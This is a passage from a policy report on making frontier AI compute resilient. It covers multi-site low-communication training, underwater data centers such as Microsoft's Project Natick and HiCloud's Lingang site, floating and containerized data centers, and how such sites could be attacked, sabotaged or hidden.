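The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting computing power by a third. If that held at frontier scale, a gigawatt spread over eight sites would be equivalent to about 670 megawatts at one site. Epoch AI extrapolates that with 10,000 sites, a developer would need six times the computing power to make up for the loss.

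A newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), does better in tests. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

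In this version, each group of chips sends a different piece of the model at each step, and a central program merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slower groups. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. Eight separate groups spent 88 percent of the available chip time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single cluster, even when the cluster could continue with fewer chips while waiting for repairs.

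Spreading a training run across eight sites could help a great deal against an attack, because losing one site would cost the developer about an eighth of its computing power and would not stop the run. The central program coordinating the sites would be an obvious target, but it runs on ordinary processors, so keeping a spare elsewhere should be cheap.

However, the evidence comes from small models. Google used thousands of real chips and simulated the rest. It compared quality only on models of up to 9 billion weights, while the largest training jobs now involve trillions. The results after further training were mixed. In one comparison, the new method scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 percent against 21.4) and higher on a math test (35.4 against 23.8).

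At the end of 2025, the largest finished training runs over the public internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest conventional runs, by Epoch AI's count. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-weight model this way and published the results in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible and that the main obstacle is gathering enough chips. A government or large company with a gigawatt of chips would not have that problem, so low-communication training might work for it sooner, but nobody has published such a run.

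Under this method, each site must also be large enough to hold a full copy of the model. Each of Meta's copies occupied thousands of chips. At about 370 chips per megawatt, 4,000 chips need roughly 11 megawatts, so a single container or small satellite could not hold a copy of a frontier model. Pluralis Research has avoided this limit by splitting a model among many small machines and compressing the data they send each other, but that model had only 8 billion weights.

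### Jobs that need much less

Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because each request goes to one copy of the model, which may need a rack or less. Even a site of a few megawatts can run useful inference.

Experiments consist of many separate jobs, most of them much smaller than the final training run. Together they use many times more computing power than the final run, according to Epoch AI, so a developer could move much of its work to modest sites.

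Part of training is becoming more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that scored best. Scattered computers can produce the attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines for its INTELLECT-2 model, and producing the attempts took four times as much computing power as learning from them. If training keeps shifting in this direction, less of it will have to happen in one place.

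Storing the weights takes almost no power. A model with two trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up four terabytes and fits on a single large hard drive. A checkpoint that can resume training is several times larger because it also includes the running totals that guide later updates to the weights. A developer could still keep copies in many places, and sending the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about an hour.

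## Underwater data centers

An underwater data center is a group of servers in a sealed container on the seabed, connected to shore by cable. The design suits AI in one respect, because AI chips produce a lot of heat and the sea can absorb it. Companies have built only small ones so far. The largest whose power use is public draws 2.3 megawatts, less than 1/400 of the one-gigawatt yardstick.

### How a seabed module works

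The usual container is a steel cylinder that can withstand the water pressure. Engineers install the server racks on land, replace the air with dry nitrogen at ordinary atmospheric pressure, and seal the ends. Without oxygen and moisture, the metal parts corrode much more slowly. Fans blow the nitrogen through the servers and across heat exchangers, where seawater flowing through pipes absorbs the heat and carries it back to the sea. A barge lowers the cylinder to the seabed, and a cable from the shore supplies electricity and carries data through optical fibers.

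Nobody can go inside while the servers are running. When a server breaks, software moves its work to another, and the broken one stays in place until a barge raises the whole cylinder.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also describes a design from the American company Subsea Cloud, in which the servers sit in a container filled with a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid carries the servers' heat to the container walls. It barely compresses, so the pressure inside can match the pressure outside, and the walls can be thinner.

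The modules built so far lie between 9 and 36 meters down, where the water temperature changes with the seasons but stays low enough to save a lot of power on cooling. Cooling used 3 percent of the power in Microsoft's first trial, compared with a historical 25 to 40 percent in air-cooled data centers on land. The saving over a modern liquid-cooled site would be smaller.

### Project Natick

The best evidence about how servers fare on the seabed comes from Microsoft's Project Natick, which began with a proposal co-written by Sean James, an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. In August 2015 the team sank a vessel of about 17 tonnes, holding a single rack of servers, in roughly 10 meters of water about a kilometer off the California coast. It ran for 105 days without a leak or a hardware failure, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Undersea Data Center*, and Microsoft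 used it for some live work from its cloud business.

In June 2018 Microsoft placed a much bigger vessel 36 meters down off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. It was 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters wide, about the size of a shipping container, and held 12 racks with 864 servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. It drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid. None of the servers had the kind of chips used to train frontier models.

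Microsoft says the vessel went from the factory to full operation in less than 90 days. Lowering it took a full day of unusually calm weather at a site where storm waves can exceed 18 meters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft has deployed an underwater data center off the Scottish coast* (2018), the crew used a barge, a crane, ten winches and an underwater robot, which fetched the end of the power and data cable from the seabed. Raising the vessel in July 2020 took another full day.

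Microsoft reported that the submerged servers failed at an eighth of the rate of a comparison group on land. According to the trade publication DCD, 6 of 855 servers (0.7 percent) failed on the seabed over 25 months and eight days, compared with 8 of 135 (5.9 percent) in an ordinary data center.

Neither Microsoft nor DCD explains why one counts 864 submerged servers and the other 855. The vessel's racks held 72 servers each. Two such racks on land would have held 144, which is also nine more than the 135 in the comparison. Microsoft may have left nine machines out of both groups for the same reason, though this is a guess. Six failures among 864 servers give almost the same rate as six among 855. TechRadar and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* both reported eight failures underwater. Eight would make the underwater failure rate about one-sixth of the rate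 on land, which does not fit Microsoft's claim, so both probably used the land group's figure by mistake.

The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 14 failures, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one third to about one twenty-fourth. The submerged servers almost certainly did better, since they had 6 of the 14 failures and would have had about 12 if the failure rates were equal. But with only one vessel and one comparison group, a bad batch of parts or mistakes by a technician on land could explain some of the difference.

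It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sea. Microsoft suspects that the main causes were the nitrogen and the absence of people to bump into things. A locked, nitrogen-filled room on land would have both advantages, and Microsoft said it might be able to reproduce them there. DCD also lists the sea's steady temperature as a factor, but good cooling on land can keep the temperature steady too. To tell these causes apart, Microsoft would have needed a third group of servers in an identical sealed vessel on land. An owner who only wants fewer breakdowns therefore has no clear reason to put servers underwater.

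In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centers, told DCD that the company was no longer building them in the sea. "My team worked on it, and it worked," she said, without giving a reason for stopping. Teague and colleagues write that many people blame the difficulty of servicing, upgrading and replacing sealed hardware, a concern that the project's leader had earlier dismissed. In ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said that people already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land, and that servicing them under the sea would be worse.

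This explanation fits how quickly hardware now changes. Microsoft planned to leave each vessel underwater for up to five years, but a new generation of AI chips now comes out every 12 to 18 months.

### Commercial projects since Natick

Chinese companies have taken the idea furthest. Highlander, a Shenzhen-listed maker of marine navigation equipment, began tests off the island province of Hainan in 2021 through its subsidiary HiCloud. It installed its first commercial module there in 2023 and a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. Its long-term target is 100 modules. Teague and colleagues count two underwater, although ITPro wrote that 100 were already there.

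HiCloud has not disclosed which chips the Hainan modules use or how much power they draw. All 100 modules together are meant to reach two exaflops, or two billion billion calculations a second. Based on figures Teague and colleagues use for another project, 2,048 Nvidia H100 chips could do the same, if both figures are for the same numerical precision. A gigawatt site would have about 370,000 newer chips.

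HiCloud's second site is about 10 kilometers off Shanghai, in the Lingang Special Area. Caixin Global (2026) describes a 32-meter steel platform with a 1,950-ton server cabin submerged beneath it. An offshore wind farm and the onshore grid power the cabin, with diesel generators as backup. Published figures for its depth range from 10 to 35 meters. The cabin holds 2,000 servers, according to Knapp (2026) in *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source*. China Telecom has installed AI chips there, according to El.kz's *China activates world's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center*.

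The first phase of the Lingang data center has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts, in one module, as Zhang (2026) reported in February in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. Several outlets give the capacity as 24 megawatts, which is the total planned for two phases. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) dates the official opening to May. In June, Caixin Global expected construction of the second phase to start later in the year.

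The whole Lingang project has a budget of 1.6 billion yuan (about $228 million), or $9.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost $9.5 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion for a gigawatt site on land, excluding computing hardware. The comparison is weak because it is unclear whether the Lingang budget includes servers, and HiCloud has yet to build most of the project. Teague and colleagues expect the marine work to make a seabed site more expensive than one on land.

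American projects are less advanced. Subsea Cloud has announced a one-megawatt container off the coast of Washington State and a trial off Norway, but Teague and colleagues found no independent confirmation that any of its data centers is running. NetworkOcean, a startup, wanted to submerge a half-megawatt capsule in San Francisco Bay for an hour, but two California agencies pointed out that it lacked the permits. The startup has also talked of barges with 200 megawatts or more.

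### Scaling up to a gigawatt

About 4,170 vessels like the one off Orkney, which held twelve racks drawing 20 kilowatts each, would use a gigawatt. A gigawatt now supplies about 5,100 racks, or 196 kilowatts each. If twelve of these denser racks could fit in each vessel, 425 vessels would be enough.

| | Vessels like the one off Orkney | Vessels with 12 modern racks |
|---|---|---|
| Power per vessel | 0.24 MW | 2.35 MW |
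| Vessels for one gigawatt | 4,170 | 425 |
| Days of calm weather for one crew to lower them all | 4,170 | 425 |
| Seabed area, with vessels 15 to 30 meters apart | 0.9 to 3.8 km² | 0.1 to 0.4 km² |

Ten crews could lower 425 vessels in about six weeks of calm weather, and the vessels need only a small area, so their number alone would not rule out deployment. The area estimate assumes the spacing that Teague and colleagues used for a smaller cluster.

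Getting the heat out of each vessel is harder. A modern vessel would give off ten times as much heat as the Orkney one in the same space. Some reviewers of Teague and colleagues' paper doubted that anybody would use nitrogen-filled cylinders for frontier training, so the owner would probably have to pipe liquid to the chips or submerge them in it. Engineers do both on land, but no operator has publicly shown it at this density on the seabed. The Lingang module has 192 racks for its 2.3 megawatts, about 12 kilowatts per rack, so even the newest underwater data center says little about how frontier hardware would cope. <br>

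Once the heat is in the water, removing it takes little power. Microsoft's first trial drew 1.07 watts in total for every watt the servers used, and HiCloud claims 1.15 for Lingang. A gigawatt of computers on land needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total at peak, so moving them underwater might save 50 to 330 megawatts.

The vessels would also have to exchange data at very high rates. A modern rack can send 28.8 terabits per second, so twelve racks can send about 346, more than the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The distances would be short, and an owner could lay as many fibers as it needed, but every fiber would have to enter its vessel through a watertight seal, which a land site doesn't need.

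Teague and colleagues see repair as the main obstacle. They considered a run on 100,000 H100 chips, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and judged the power, the cooling and even the network feasible for a state that did not mind the cost. But they worried about the constant small maintenance that large clusters need, such as unplugging and reseating the optical parts at the ends of a cable, or cleaning dust off fibers. Those optical parts often cause trouble, and nitrogen does not make them more reliable.

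If AI servers failed as rarely as Natick's servers off Orkney, about 0.3 percent a year, a gigawatt site would lose less than 2 percent of them in five years, and a few spares would cover the loss. That assumption is optimistic because Natick's servers did ordinary cloud work, whereas a gigawatt training site would have around 100 interruptions a day at the failure rates Meta has published. Software can fix many of these, and sealing the vessels might prevent some, but the remaining faults would accumulate until a barge raised the vessel. Subsea Cloud says it could do this in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has tested that at scale.

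The owner could avoid some of this by installing many spare chips and network links. It could also use a training method that lets separate groups of chips carry on when one group fails. The seabed would then be workable at extra cost, though nobody has trained a large model on even one vessel of AI chips there.

Upgrading would be slow but less wasteful than in orbit. Microsoft planned to raise each vessel every five years, replace its computers and sink it again, and expected the vessel to last at least 20 years. A one-gigawatt data center would require raising and lowering 425 vessels for each upgrade, which would take one crew 850 days of calm weather at two days per vessel.

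### What water stops

Water quickly slows bullets and fragments, and a drone or missile meant for buildings would probably explode at the surface. The cooling equipment, which stands outdoors at a site on land, would also be underwater. Sinking a data center would therefore make it safer from a militia or a country that can attack only from the air.

A great power could attack an underwater data center with mines, torpedoes or depth charges, which navies have had for more than a century. Water also carries the shock of an explosion further than air does, so a vessel that is safe from a blast above the surface might not survive an underwater one nearby. The advantage of being underwater therefore matters least against states with large navies, the attackers Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most.

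Designs have also become more exposed to attack as they have grown more practical. HiCloud's pilot project had been hard to maintain, so at Lingang the company put the power equipment, including the transformers, on the platform above the water, where a drone could hit it. According to Caixin Global, the move cut maintenance costs drastically.

Operators also tend to announce where their modules are. Lin-gang Special Area's official page *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026) places the Lingang modules beside the turbines, between two phases of the local wind farm. Ships need to know where not to drop anchor, so nautical charts normally mark cables and structures on the seabed. But a fixed site on a public chart is as easy to find, identify and locate as a campus on land, so the water protects it only by making it harder to reach and destroy.

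### Cables, anchors and sabotage

An attacker may be able to shut down an underwater data center by cutting its cables, without touching the modules. Every seabed data center so far has depended on a cable for its electricity and data. Lingang has two 35-kilovolt cables and a control center on land, and although it stands next to a wind farm, HiCloud buys its electricity through the state grid. A single modern cable can carry a gigawatt, according to Teague and colleagues, so one or two cables could supply all 425 vessels. Spreading the chips over hundreds of vessels would not help, because a cable break could stop them all.

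Undersea cables often break by accident, and some recent breaks may have been deliberate. On 25 December 2024 Estlink 2, a 650-megawatt power cable between Finland and Estonia, failed. Finnish investigators suspected that an oil tanker, the *Eagle S*, had dragged its anchor across it. Repairs took about six months, and an outage that long could outlast a whole training run. An anchor had also damaged a gas pipeline between the two countries in October 2023.

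The wait could be longer in a war. Teague and colleagues estimate that the world has around 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle heavy power cables. Spare cables laid along different routes would make a single accident much less serious, but a determined attacker would have only a few more targets to hit.

Sabotage on the seabed is also easy to deny. A broken cable might be the fault of a careless ship, whereas a missile strike on a data center would clearly be an act of war. In September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. Denmark, Germany and Sweden told the United Nations Security Council that the explosions were deliberate, but Teague and colleagues note that it has been difficult to establish who was responsible. A scuba diver could have reached Natick off Orkney, and underwater vehicles can work far deeper. Underwater sites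 may therefore be more tempting to attack than sites on land, though guards, patrols and seabed sensors could reduce the risk.

However, a broken cable would usually be easier to recover from than a missile strike on a server hall on land, which could destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware that would take much longer to replace. Breaking a cable destroys no chips, and the developer can resume from its last checkpoint once a ship has repaired the cable. Putting a data center on the seabed might therefore protect the owner's chips quite well but do little to prevent delays.

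### Disrupting storage with sound

Sound travels well in water, and hard disks are sensitive to vibration. *AquaSonic* (Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sound could disrupt servers in a submerged metal box. In a laboratory tank, sound cut the speed of a group of disks by 17 to 100 percent, even though the group could tolerate the loss of a disk. After 2.4 minutes of sound, a storage system spread over several machines stopped responding and dropped one of the machines. In a lake, disk speed fell by 61 percent with the source about six meters away, the furthest the dock allowed. Some drives suffered permanent damage within minutes, according to the University of Florida (2024), where most of the team worked.

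The finding matters less for AI training than for data centers that rely on hard disks. Solid-state drives have no moving parts and were almost immune in the tests, although systems that used them only as a small, fast layer in front of hard disks still slowed down. Natick carried thousands of terabytes of hard-disk storage, but AI chips do their calculations without disks, and a training site could use solid-state drives for its working data and keep its checkpoints on land. The test box was also smaller and simpler than a real pressure vessel, so attacks on a real vessel might work from shorter or longer distances than in the tests.

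Sheldon and colleagues also built a detector that recognized 98.2 percent of the attacks in their data with no false alarms. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) covers the next step, locating the source of the sound.

### Hiding a site on the seabed

An owner could instead try to keep the site secret. Teague and colleagues studied how well a state could hide an underwater cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts. They were concerned about a country secretly breaking a treaty that limits AI, but a rival looking for a cluster to sabotage would face the same problem of finding it.

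Heat turns out to be a poor clue. Microsoft's researchers wrote that the water a few meters downstream of a Natick vessel would be a few thousandths of a degree warmer at most, as Scientific American reported. For the larger cluster, Teague and colleagues calculated the rise in surface temperature as

power ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A current of 0.17 meters a second would keep a 200-megawatt cluster from warming the surface by more than 0.3 degrees Celsius, assuming the cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through only the top 10 meters. The surface temperature naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster than 0.17 meters a second. By the same formula, a gigawatt from 425 vessels spaced 15 to 30 meters apart would need a similar current, 0.13 to 0.27 meters a second, because the heat would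 be spread over a wider area. A gigawatt site in a strong current might therefore be invisible to a heat-sensing satellite.

In calm water, by contrast, such as a lake or a sheltered bay, even 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, though that water enters the sea at the surface, where it is easiest to detect.

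The site's transformers would also hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, as transformers on land do. Teague and colleagues estimate that underwater microphones could pick up a 150-to-200-megawatt cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so a listener would usually have to enter them. A gigawatt site would be about five to seven times as powerful, and by their formula the sound would carry roughly three times as far, perhaps 15 to 60 kilometers. The upper end is doubtful, since they warn that the formula exaggerates long ranges in shallow water, but if it is even partly right, a rival could sometimes listen legally from outside territorial waters.

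A rival could not identify the cluster from its hum alone, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. A single offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole cluster, so a site next to a wind farm, like Lingang, would be especially hard to pick out. To confirm what was there, the rival would probably have to image the seabed with sonar from an underwater vehicle, which the owner might detect.

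Building the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the few shipyards that can make pressure vessels are large and visible to satellites. Cable-laying ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot ships that stop broadcasting. A gigawatt of electricity would have to come from a coastal power plant or substation, and an observer might notice that nothing nearby seemed to use it. A state might avoid attention by finishing before its rivals started looking, or by passing the work off as the construction of a wind farm.

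To keep a seabed data center hidden, its operator would also have to keep crews away. If a large training run needed frequent repairs, the site would be harder to operate and also easier to find, because barges would keep returning to the same empty patch of sea and each visit would give a rival another chance to notice.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to hide a data center would do better to put it in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians and new chips could arrive by truck. They consider a seabed site possible, but only for an owner that cared about secrecy far more than cost or speed.

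A small seabed site would be more practical, since a few megawatts would be enough for useful inference. A Microsoft team that serves customers with "tactical and critical" data centers took an interest in the results of Project Natick.

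## Floating and containerized data centers

Data centers on barges or in shipping containers avoid the worst problem with underwater ones, which is that technicians can't enter the sealed vessel. Their owners can also move them, in principle. But most planned floating data centers would move only once, from a shipyard to a mooring beside the shore.

Developers of floating and containerized data centers are trying to avoid shortages of land, grid power and drinking water, as well as objections from neighbors. They advertise fast construction and cheap cooling, not protection from attack.

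### Barges at a mooring

The main working example is a converted barge from 1969. DCD reported that a California shipyard added 125 tons of steel and towed it to the Port of Stockton for permanent mooring. Its owner, Nautilus Data Technologies, opened it as a data center in 2021. River water cools the servers and returns to the river about 2.5 degrees Celsius warmer. The barge can supply about 6.5 megawatts to its computers, and an AI company agreed to use 2.5 megawatts of that. An office and a warehouse stand on the bank, and an 18-mile fiber ring on land carries the data, according to Converge Digest's *Nautilus Floating Data Center connected via fiber*.

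The engineering worked, but Nautilus did not build a second barge. It put the first up for sale for $45 million in November 2024, according to Baxtel's *Nautilus Stockton*, although tenants had leased 86 percent of it. DCD reports that the company now focuses on selling cooling equipment and needs a partner to take over its plans for more barges.

Keppel, a Singaporean company, is building a 25-megawatt floating data center that should be ready in 2028, about nine years after the idea originated. w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that it already has a large cloud customer. The project will occupy more land (9,870 square meters) than water (7,580), because the substations, offices and diesel tanks are on shore.

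The largest project with a contract is in Texas. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, is designing 50-megawatt units for the developer Mousterian, which wants to moor them in a river. According to a Bloomberg report from 30 November, quoted in Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026), the project could have two units, which would take power from the local grid, and a final order depends on finding a tenant. Samsung prefers rivers and sheltered water because of hurricanes. It says it could deliver a unit from its Korean yard in as little as 12 months, about a year faster than a comparable project on land, at roughly the same overall cost.

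*Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) gives 2028 as the expected opening date and reports that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society that checks ships and offshore structures against technical standards, approved the 50-megawatt design in August. According to ABS (2026), however, it agreed in August only to review the design in detail. Earlier in the year it had given the design "approval in principle", which means that it found the concept feasible. It also gave approval in principle to a 200-megawatt version.

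Several other floating data center projects are no further along. Seatrium, also from Singapore, has approval in principle for a 30-megawatt barge without engines that would be moored at a jetty, and Hanwha Ocean has released a 60-megawatt design. Samsung and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 that covers floating data centers. A Dallas-based partner of Samsung has promised 1.5 gigawatts within 36 months, according to TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*. That would take 30 of the 50-megawatt units, none of which has been ordered yet.

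### Converted ships

An old ship already has a hull, air conditioning, water intakes and generators. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), a Japanese shipping company, has two plans to reuse these features for data centers. In July 2025 it agreed to develop a floating data center with Kinetics, whose parent company, Karpowership, owns ships that carry power plants and supply electricity to the shore. Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* describes two vessels, one with the computers and one with the generators.

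The converted ship would be 120 meters long and have 20 to 73 megawatts of capacity. According to PortNews, it could get electricity from a power ship, the local grid, or wind and solar, and would connect to an internet exchange on shore and a submarine cable. MOL planned to start the conversion in 2026 and open the data center in 2027.

MOL's second agreement, with Hitachi (2026), covers market research and feasibility studies, with operations planned for 2027 or later. Hitachi estimates that a conversion takes about a year and notes that a car carrier has around 54,000 square meters of floor, comparable to one of Japan's largest data centers on land. AI racks draw so much power that a 73-megawatt ship would need fewer than 400 of them, so floor space matters less than it used to, and the difficulty is supplying power and removing heat.

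A rival Japanese group, led by the shipping company NYK, also decided to begin in port. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that the group sees access, telecommunications and independent power as significant technical challenges farther offshore. Operators would need to solve all three before a ship could leave the quay and keep computing.

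*Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, 2026) describes the Kraaken, a planned movable 100-megawatt ship that would combine a power plant, a data center and a desalination plant.

### Platforms that make their own power

Panthalassa, a startup from Portland, Oregon, wants to build data centers that don't depend on the shore. It raised $140 million in May 2026 to build 278-foot steel structures that drift in the Pacific and run AI chips on wave energy. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Panthalassa plans to test its next version before it begins commercial deployment in 2027.

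Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, makes floats that move with the waves and drive a generator directly. One float spent 13 months at sea, ending in spring 2024, and kept generating in waves up to 40 feet high. It produced about 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what one modern AI rack uses. Mocean now plans 500-kilowatt floats with solar panels, batteries and a satellite link. It aims to reach a gigawatt within five years, which would take 2,000 of these floats. Its chief executive says that people on land would barely be able to see them, but a rival could look for them in other ways.

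According to TechSpot, one reason developers accept so little power per platform is that laying a cable to shore can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven.

Aikido Technologies, based in San Francisco, has designed a floating platform with a 15-to-18-megawatt wind turbine, batteries, and 10 to 12 megawatts of AI computing in its legs. Offshore turbines typically average about half their maximum output, so this one would average 7.5 to 9 megawatts, less than its computers could use. Electrek's *Floating wind turbines could soon power AI data centers at sea* reports that wind and batteries would run the data center most of the time. The rest of the time, it would need power from another source or have to stop its chips. Aikido planned to launch a much smaller first unit, of 100 kilowatts, off Norway by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US startup plans to build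 data centers inside ocean-based wind turbines* (2026).

Nuclear reactors would supply power on calm days. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge that has supplied the Arctic town of Pevek since 2020, is the only floating nuclear power station in the world (Blum 2026, *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers*). It can generate about 70 megawatts. Bluecore Energy, a California startup founded in January 2026, wants to put 10-megawatt reactors on barges that tugboats could move. Port officials say the project is years away and still needs state and federal approval, and California has banned new nuclear plants since 1976.

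| Project | Computing capacity per unit | Power source | Status in late 2026 | Units for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | 6.5 MW | Shore | Running since 2021 | 154 |
| Keppel, Singapore | 25 MW | Shore | Under construction | 40 |
| Samsung and Mousterian, Texas | 50 MW | Shore | Engineering contract, no tenant | 20 |
| Samsung's larger design | 200 MW | Undecided | Approval in principle | 5 |
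| MOL and Kinetics | 20–73 MW | Power ship or shore | Agreement to develop | 14–50 |
| Aikido | 10–12 MW | Wind and batteries | 100 kW prototype planned | 84–100 |
| Mocean | 0.5 MW | Waves and sun | 10 kW generator tested | 2,000 |

### From Sun's container to AI modules

Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, unveiled a data center in a 20-foot shipping container in 2006. It held about 250 servers and could use up to 200 kilowatts. The customer had to supply electricity, chilled water and a network cable. Google had begun filling containers with servers in 2005, and in 2009 it revealed a site with 45 of them. Each held up to 1,160 servers and drew about 250 kilowatts. Google's containers stayed inside a building. Containers let companies assemble servers in a factory, and their mobility was mostly incidental.

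Armed forces had more use for mobility. In 2020 Microsoft began offering a container-sized data center for remote places, and in 2023 Amazon offered one to the US military. Both can use a satellite link where there is no fiber. These units process drone video or run software for a field headquarters, which takes far less computing than training an AI model.

AI chips have increased the amount of computing a container can hold. One modern rack uses nearly as much power as one of Google's whole containers. A module with a megawatt of computing holds about five such racks, or 370 chips. Armada, an American company, announced a megawatt-scale module in 2025. Compute Forecast's *Fossefall Taps Armada for Nordic AI Expansion* (2026) reports that the developer Fossefall has chosen Armada to supply modular AI sites across Scandinavia. Seatrium's 30-megawatt barge would also be modular, with six 5-megawatt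 modules that each have their own cooling and power distribution, according to MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium's 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026).

### What "mobile" means

Tugs could tow the Nautilus barge, Keppel's data center and Samsung's Texas units to another site, but only if it already had a mooring, a large power connection and fiber. Google's containers could also be moved only to a prepared site.

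A converted ship or a truckload of containers could move in days. Hitachi presents this as a way to follow shifts in demand, which implies a move every few years. Moving often for defense would be expensive. If a 50-megawatt ship changed berth once a month and took five days to unplug, sail and reconnect, its chips would be idle a sixth of the time. Each berth would also need its own connection for about 60 megawatts, most of which would go unused while the ship was elsewhere. The MX shelter plan also left most sites empty, but an unused concrete shelter costs less than an unused substation.

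A data center that computes while moving has to carry its power supply, shed its heat and communicate by radio. Panthalassa's platforms would do this, but they would drift with the water. A ship should be able to do it too. The engines of the largest container ships produce 60 to 80 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt data center needs about as much power as one of these ships produces for propulsion. The ship would need a second power plant to sail at full speed during training. Only small computers can run on a moving truck.

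It is also uncertain how waves would affect servers. Nautilus's experience on a calm river doesn't show how they would perform on a ship in a storm. Samsung signed an agreement with the server maker Supermicro in 2026 to find out whether AI servers run reliably on water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*.

### Power, fuel and cooling

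Consider three mobile data centers with 1 megawatt, 50 megawatts and 1 gigawatt of computers, all running on diesel. Cooling and electrical losses add at least 20 percent by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so they need 1.2, 60 and 1,200 megawatts of electricity. A good generator gets about 4 kilowatt-hours from a liter of diesel, or 40 percent of the energy in it. The daily fuel use is therefore

megawatts of electricity × 24 hours × 250 liters per megawatt-hour

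which is 7,200 liters a day for the smallest. The table also gives the fuel for a 100-day training run and the flow of cooling water if the water warms by only 2.5 degrees, as it does at Stockton.

| | 1 MW of computers | 50 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-megawatt containers needed | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Or 50-megawatt ships needed | – | 1 | 20 |
| Generators, without spares | 1 diesel set on a trailer | 2 trailer-mounted gas turbines of 30 MW | 40 such turbines |
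| Diesel per day | 7,200 liters | 360,000 liters | 7.2 million liters |
| Tanker trucks per day (30,000 liters each) | 1 every four days | 12 | 240 |
| Diesel for 100 days | 600 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes |
| Cooling water | 0.1 tonnes per second | 4.8 tonnes per second | 96 tonnes per second |

A one-megawatt data center on trucks is easy to supply with fuel, but a 50-megawatt site needs a tanker of diesel every two hours, and a one-gigawatt site needs one every six minutes. Gas turbines would burn more than this, because they are less efficient than the calculation assumes. Cost is a smaller problem than delivery. At 80 cents a liter, 100 days of diesel for a gigawatt would cost about $580 million, little more than 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for building and equipping such a site.

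Ships can run much longer without refueling. A 50-megawatt ship could run for about a month on 10,000 tonnes of fuel. A large liquefied natural gas (LNG) carrier's cargo of about 78,000 tonnes would run a 50-megawatt data center for a year, or a one-gigawatt data center for 18 days, if a power plant turned half of the gas's energy into electricity. Samsung's design can include fuel cells that run on LNG. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* proposes a similar arrangement, with 75-to-100-megawatt barges moored around a vessel that carries gas turbines. The campus it illustrates has six barges and a total capacity of 450 megawatts, but it is still a concept.

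Three of the largest existing Karpowership power ships, which can each generate about 470 megawatts, could supply a gigawatt of computers, but they would need regular deliveries of gas. Reactors would avoid those deliveries, and Blum reports that a nuclear-powered ship needs new fuel only every two or three years. But supplying a gigawatt would take 18 barges like the *Akademik Lomonosov* or 120 of Bluecore's.

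Floating data centers are easy to cool, because even 96 tonnes of water a second is small compared with the flow of a large river or the volume of the open sea. Data centers on trucks have to use air. Removing a megawatt of heat with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 55 cubic meters of air a second, so each container needs big fans and plenty of open space around it. At 40 percent efficiency, the generators and computers together release 3 megawatts of heat for every megawatt the chips use, so a mobile site with its own generators would give off more heat than an ordinary data center of the same size.

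### Training, inference and backup

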